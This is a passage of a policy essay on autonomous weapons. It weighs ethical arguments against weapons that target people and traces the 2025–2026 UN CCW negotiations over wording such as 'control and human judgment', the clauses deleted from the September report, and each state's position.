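The mines that most states banned are set off by people, while the CAPTOR mine attacks submarines. A submarine may have a hundred people on board, so the difference between them can't be that attacks on objects kill fewer people.

Heyns limits his argument to force against human beings, but he includes people whom a weapon kills incidentally. He thinks they are more clearly reduced to objects than the weapon's targets are. His argument therefore also applies to the crew of an enemy radar. The table shows how the three arguments apply to three targets.

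| Argument | Soldiers | A radar with a crew | An unattended radar in an empty desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Applies | Applies to the crew and anyone nearby | Doesn't apply |
| Prudential judgment | Applies | Applies, because people may die | Hardly applies |
| Freedom not to shoot | Applies | Applies, because someone could spare the crew | Doesn't apply |

The third argument may apply even to a radar with a crew, although people seldom feel pity for a vehicle. Stigler spared a bomber, presumably for the sake of the men inside it.

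So the three arguments depend on whether anyone is likely to die, not on whether the target profile describes a person or an object. Someone who accepts the dignity argument in full should object to the original radar hunt as well as the drone at the stream.

There are other reasons to be stricter about weapons that target people. A working air-defense radar threatens aircraft whatever its crew is thinking, but a soldier becomes an unlawful target as soon as he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that targets soldiers has to detect that change. Heller thinks recognizing surrender takes little more than recognizing objects. Schwarz and Renic answer that software still has trouble recognizing what people are doing, especially in bad weather or from unfamiliar angles. The radar's crew can also switch off the transmitter or leave the vehicle, while a man whom a drone recognizes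 by his shape has no similar option.

These reasons support a rule like the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, even for someone who rejects the dignity argument. But they depend partly on how well machines recognize surrender and injury, so they would weaken as the technology improved. The dignity argument wouldn't weaken, but it gives the radar's crew the same claim to human consideration as the man at the stream.

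## Which words have governments fought over, and what do the words change?

In its 2018 paper, the United States called for human judgment, while others called for meaningful human control. The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, put both "judgment" and "control" into his rolling text. Delegations then argued about whether the two words describe one requirement or two, and about how early a person can meet such a requirement.

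### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In the December 2025 version of its text, the GGE on LAWS wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. On September 1, 2026, Sweden's delegate said that "meaningful human control" had had broad support for years, and that Sweden and many other states had accepted the longer phrase as a concession. These remarks come from a machine-made transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

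"Context-appropriate" resembles the American term "appropriate" and lets the requirement vary from case to case. "Human" applies to both "judgment" and "control". The singular verb "is" makes judgment and control one thing, which the United States disliked.

The December text attached five measures to the phrase. States should:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethics;
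- make sure that those using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a human;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

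The radar hunt would probably satisfy a text that required "control". The commander made a legal assessment, set the area and the time, and chose a military target. The munition can't rewrite its profile, and if it disables itself after two hours, it needs no radio link. So such a text could still allow a weapon that nobody can recall.

The phrase doesn't settle whether her assessment has to come before or during the weapon's search. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a background paper that in den Bosch submitted that year on the phrase and "the critical functions of LAWS". Launching a munition to find its own target is hard to justify if human judgment has to accompany those functions, but a good plan may be enough if judgment can come first.

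In September 2025, delegations were still debating what the phrase meant, but 42 states declared themselves ready to move toward negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States, however, objected to combining the terms "in a single package" because states already understood them differently and a combined standard would leave even more room for interpretation, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wanted the group to spell out the existing legal rules and the measures that help people follow them.

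### "Good faith human judgement and care"

By March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard based on meaningful human control or on the chair's phrase, according to the Lieber Institute. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care."

It argued that the law already requires human judgment in distinguishing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions, and that people remain accountable whatever weapon they use. It also argued that a fixed standard of control would put armed forces at a disadvantage against adversaries that don't follow one. This second argument is weaker against a treaty than against a national policy, because a treaty could bind the adversaries too, though that won't reassure a government that expects them to cheat. The first argument is correct but incomplete, because the existing rules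 don't specify how long before a strike the judgment can be made.

The GGE had used the term "good faith" before. As American and Indian delegates pointed out in September, the group agreed in 2019 that people make certain judgments in good faith, based on the information they have at the time.

The American phrase would rule out approving every strike by reflex, because an operator who does this may be honest but isn't taking care. But "good faith" and "care" describe how a person behaves, while "control" also concerns what they can do to the weapon or its effects. The commander in the radar hunt can act honestly and carefully, then learn of the refugees ten minutes after launch and be unable to help them. A reviewer applying the American phrase would ask whether she should have foreseen this, and one applying "human control" could also ask why she had no way to stop the attack.

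### Which noun does "human" belong to?

For the final session, in den Bosch proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". He said some delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". To balance the new word order, he added a sentence under which human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly". The text also no longer contained "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph listed factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

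The United States welcomed the change. Its delegate said the group had never agreed on "human control" and that "control" should have its ordinary meaning, since armed forces had built automated measures of control into weapons for decades. In that sense, the munition's two-hour timer is a measure of control, even though no human operates it after launch. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Israel's reason was that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept makes it easy to read the phrase as ongoing human control over the weapon.

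Other delegations feared that the new word order would let a machine exercise control. Portugal said that people could read it as allowing control without a human in the loop, and Peru refused any wording that suggested the system might control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. Egypt objected that judgment has to come first, because people decide what the law requires and then use control to put that decision into effect. It argued that if control came first, a weapon might seem compliant because of its technical mechanisms alone.

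The added sentence resolves much of this, since it names human beings as the ones who exercise control. Spain, Italy and Canada accepted the new order provided the sentence stayed. Germany preferred the old order but thought the content of the paragraphs mattered more, which seems right. Setting a timer is a form of indirect control in either word order. It matters much more whether the person who sets it must still be able to act on a change of mind afterwards.

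### Can a judgment before launch be enough?

Ireland made the clearest attempt to limit reliance on judgments made before a weapon is activated. Its proposal would let people exercise control directly or indirectly, but they would have to retain the judgment needed to determine that the weapon's effects would be lawful and remain able to act on it "throughout the operation of the system". Ireland denied that this meant constant direct control. It wanted to prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely".

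Singapore replied that in air defense, where threats arrive within seconds, nobody could intervene meaningfully during the operation. Germany liked the proposal but suggested dropping "throughout the operation of the system", because the words might imply constant oversight. If they stay, the commander in the radar hunt probably fails the requirement, because she can't act on a new judgment after launch. If they are dropped, she could argue that she gave effect to her judgment by setting the boundary and the time limit.

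Some of the states that stressed early judgment also wanted limits on it. Czechia said that people can exercise judgment during legal review, testing and preparation, for example by setting the target profile and the limits on place and time. This view is very close to the intention account, but Czechia added that people may not hand the legal judgment to another autonomous system, which would rule out a machine that weighs civilian harm for itself. France also accepted indirect control during development or deployment. Switzerland accepted measures taken before use, but insisted that a prior assessment wasn't enough unless people implemented the measures. Austria went further and rejected any wording that made a one-off authorization sufficient, because circumstances can change.

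In den Bosch had tried to make indirect control conditional on people determining, from the attack's anticipated effects, that it will comply with the law. The United States objected that existing law doesn't require a specific determination of compliance and that making one isn't always practical. Russia asked who would decide whether someone had forecast the effects correctly. That is a reasonable question about any rule based on foresight, but deleting the condition wouldn't remove it, because the law of proportionality already depends on what attackers expect.

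In a narrower dispute, states disagreed about which weapons to exclude from the characterization of lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon is excluded if people have determined its specific target, and some states wanted to require that people also determine the moment or circumstances of the engagement. Israel replied that the question is who determines the target, and that once people have done so, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". China likewise pointed out that the operator of a passively activated weapon can't know the exact moment of engagement in advance. Brazil worried that a weapon might be excluded because someone had named its target, even if the operators knew nothing about the circumstances in which it would strike.

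Israel's argument works for a missile fired at a particular radar a few seconds away. It is less convincing if the missile arrives an hour later, when a bus may be parked beside the radar. It doesn't cover the radar hunt, because the commander chose only a category of target, and nobody had determined which radar the munition would attack.

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on September 4 that, in its understanding, the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Few would dispute the second point, since Ireland and Stop Killer Robots had also said that control needn't be constant and direct.

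The ICRC and Türkiye both deny that control over a weapon's effects is a new standard, but for opposite reasons. The ICRC holds that the law already obliges people to anticipate, direct and limit those effects in each attack, whereas Türkiye denies that customary law contains a separate requirement of human control. If the two agreed on a sentence about control, the ICRC could cite it as a statement of what states must do, and Türkiye could cite it as a description of what many states do anyway.

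### Requirements or a menu?

States also disagreed about whether the measures attached to the phrase were compulsory. South Korea, India and Czechia regarded them as examples. The United States wanted either a longer list of options or a list confined to measures that are always necessary, and it doubted that changing parameters and deactivation are always necessary. Egypt complained that the latest draft didn't specify who had to carry out the measures and contained no verb of obligation. The ICRC replied that all the measures were necessary and already very general. The clause on area and duration, for instance, sets no maximum for either.

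The limit on the number of engagements was especially contested. Czechia supported In den Bosch's proposal to delete it, because a missile-defense system may have to fire many times in a short period. Italy argued that such a limit might lead armed forces to field more weapons. Stop Killer Robots said it couldn't see why a state that meant to obey the law would refuse to consider one. A limit would change little for an aircraft with six missiles, which can attack at most six radars anyway, but it could matter a great deal for a gun with thousands of rounds.

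### What disappeared in September

UNODA lists a draft report of July 7, a revised draft of September 3 and the final report. When in den Bosch presented the revised draft, several delegations were ready to accept it. According to the UN transcript of that session, Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further deletions.

Further deletions followed. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* investigation based on three sources and documents. It reports that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed during about 15 hours of talks, which included a closed session with the cameras off, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. According to the United Nations transcript of the conference's preparatory committee, Austria later complained that a few delegations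 had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

The table follows the main clauses from December to the adopted report. The last column combines the summary in den Bosch gave that committee with the *Post*'s account of the deletions.

| Clause | December 2025 text | July 2026 draft | Report adopted in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgment and control | Control and human judgment |
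| Law it serves | International law, in particular the law of war | The same | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Human assessment | A human assesses legal obligations, especially the effects of target selection | The chain of command makes a legal assessment of those effects | A requirement that humans verify targets removed |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word | Both required | Both words removed |
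| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Kept | Removed |

The *Post* said the verification clause required humans to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Taken literally, this would have ruled out almost every weapon in the characterization, since those weapons engage targets without human intervention. The deleted clause may therefore have been closer to the weaker requirement in the earlier drafts, that people assess the legal effects of the weapon's selections.

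Attackers still have to verify targets under Article 57 or customary law, so the deletion doesn't permit unverified strikes. But it removes a statement about who verifies targets. A government that thinks a machine may one day complete the legal analysis would have found that statement inconvenient. Such a government would still have to explain what "human judgment" means in the adopted phrase.

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the *Post* that the changes could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. Her claim is fair in that states might now find such decisions easier to defend, but the report doesn't authorize them, because it can't override the law of war.

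"Predictable" and "reliable" were in the text for a shorter time. In den Bosch acknowledged on September 3 that the draft still contained terms that had no shared interpretation and that some delegations didn't accept as agreed legal language. He kept them because they mattered to many other delegations, and tried to define them more precisely.

Dropping the word "reliable" may matter even though the drafts still required that people be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. The commander who sent munitions among four radar trucks and forty similar civilian vehicles knew that about a third of the strikes would go wrong. She could therefore anticipate the overall result quite well, but her weapon was not very reliable. The law might still forbid the attack as disproportionate or for lack of precautions, but a reliability requirement would have stopped some such weapons before they reached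 a commander.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had argued in August for keeping these clauses. The ICRC saw predictability and reliability, together with the ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, as a practical way to apply the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. It also considered them essential to meaningful human control, presumably because someone who can't tell what a weapon will do has little control over it. The measures on judgment and control, including the human assessment, gave armed forces practical guidance, and the ICRC warned against losing their detail.

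It also argued for restoring a clause, already removed by July, that would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Its example was a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A person who approved the bus as a target in the morning might be wrong by the afternoon, but a tank would still be a military object. The clause would have made early judgments safer without requiring anyone to watch the weapon.

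### From "formulate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama together led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so they couldn't adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

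Governments gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. Its previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, so they have now agreed to write the instrument itself. When the group has finished drafting, it is to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework. Any party that dislikes the result can still block it or insist that it be nonbinding.

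Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026) was less enthusiastic in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

Even the number of supporters depends on wording. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, while Jurist describes the same states as supporting an instrument or open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they are a large majority of its 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a majority isn't enough to adopt an instrument.

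As Russia shows, it can be hard to infer a government's position from its use of the word "control". Its delegation said in September that human control is important for complying with the law, which is a stronger endorsement of the term than the United States will give. But Russia wants each state to choose the form of control and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. China welcomed the September report and supports developing rules within the convention by consensus, but has not said in those talks that the rules must be binding.

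| | Is control required? | May judgment precede launch? | Is new law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | As a means of following the rules on attacks, not as a separate standard | Yes, and people can put it into effect through measures taken before use | No, it prefers voluntary norms |
| **Russia** | Yes, but each state chooses the methods | Indirect control is acceptable, with no mandatory test of forecast effects | No |
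| **China** | It joined consensus on a report that requires control and human judgment | It gave no general answer, but noted that operators can't always fix the moment of engagement | It supports developing rules by consensus, and left their legal force open |
| **Treaty-seeking states** | Yes, and humans must exercise it | Yes, but Austria and Ireland reject relying on a single early decision | Yes, a binding protocol |
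| **ICRC** | Yes, over the weapon's effects in each attack | Yes, within strict limits that people actually apply | Yes, including a ban on targeting people |
| **Stop Killer Robots** | Yes, meaningful human control | Control needn't be constant or direct, but the weapon's operation must have firm limits | Yes, including a ban on antipersonnel systems |
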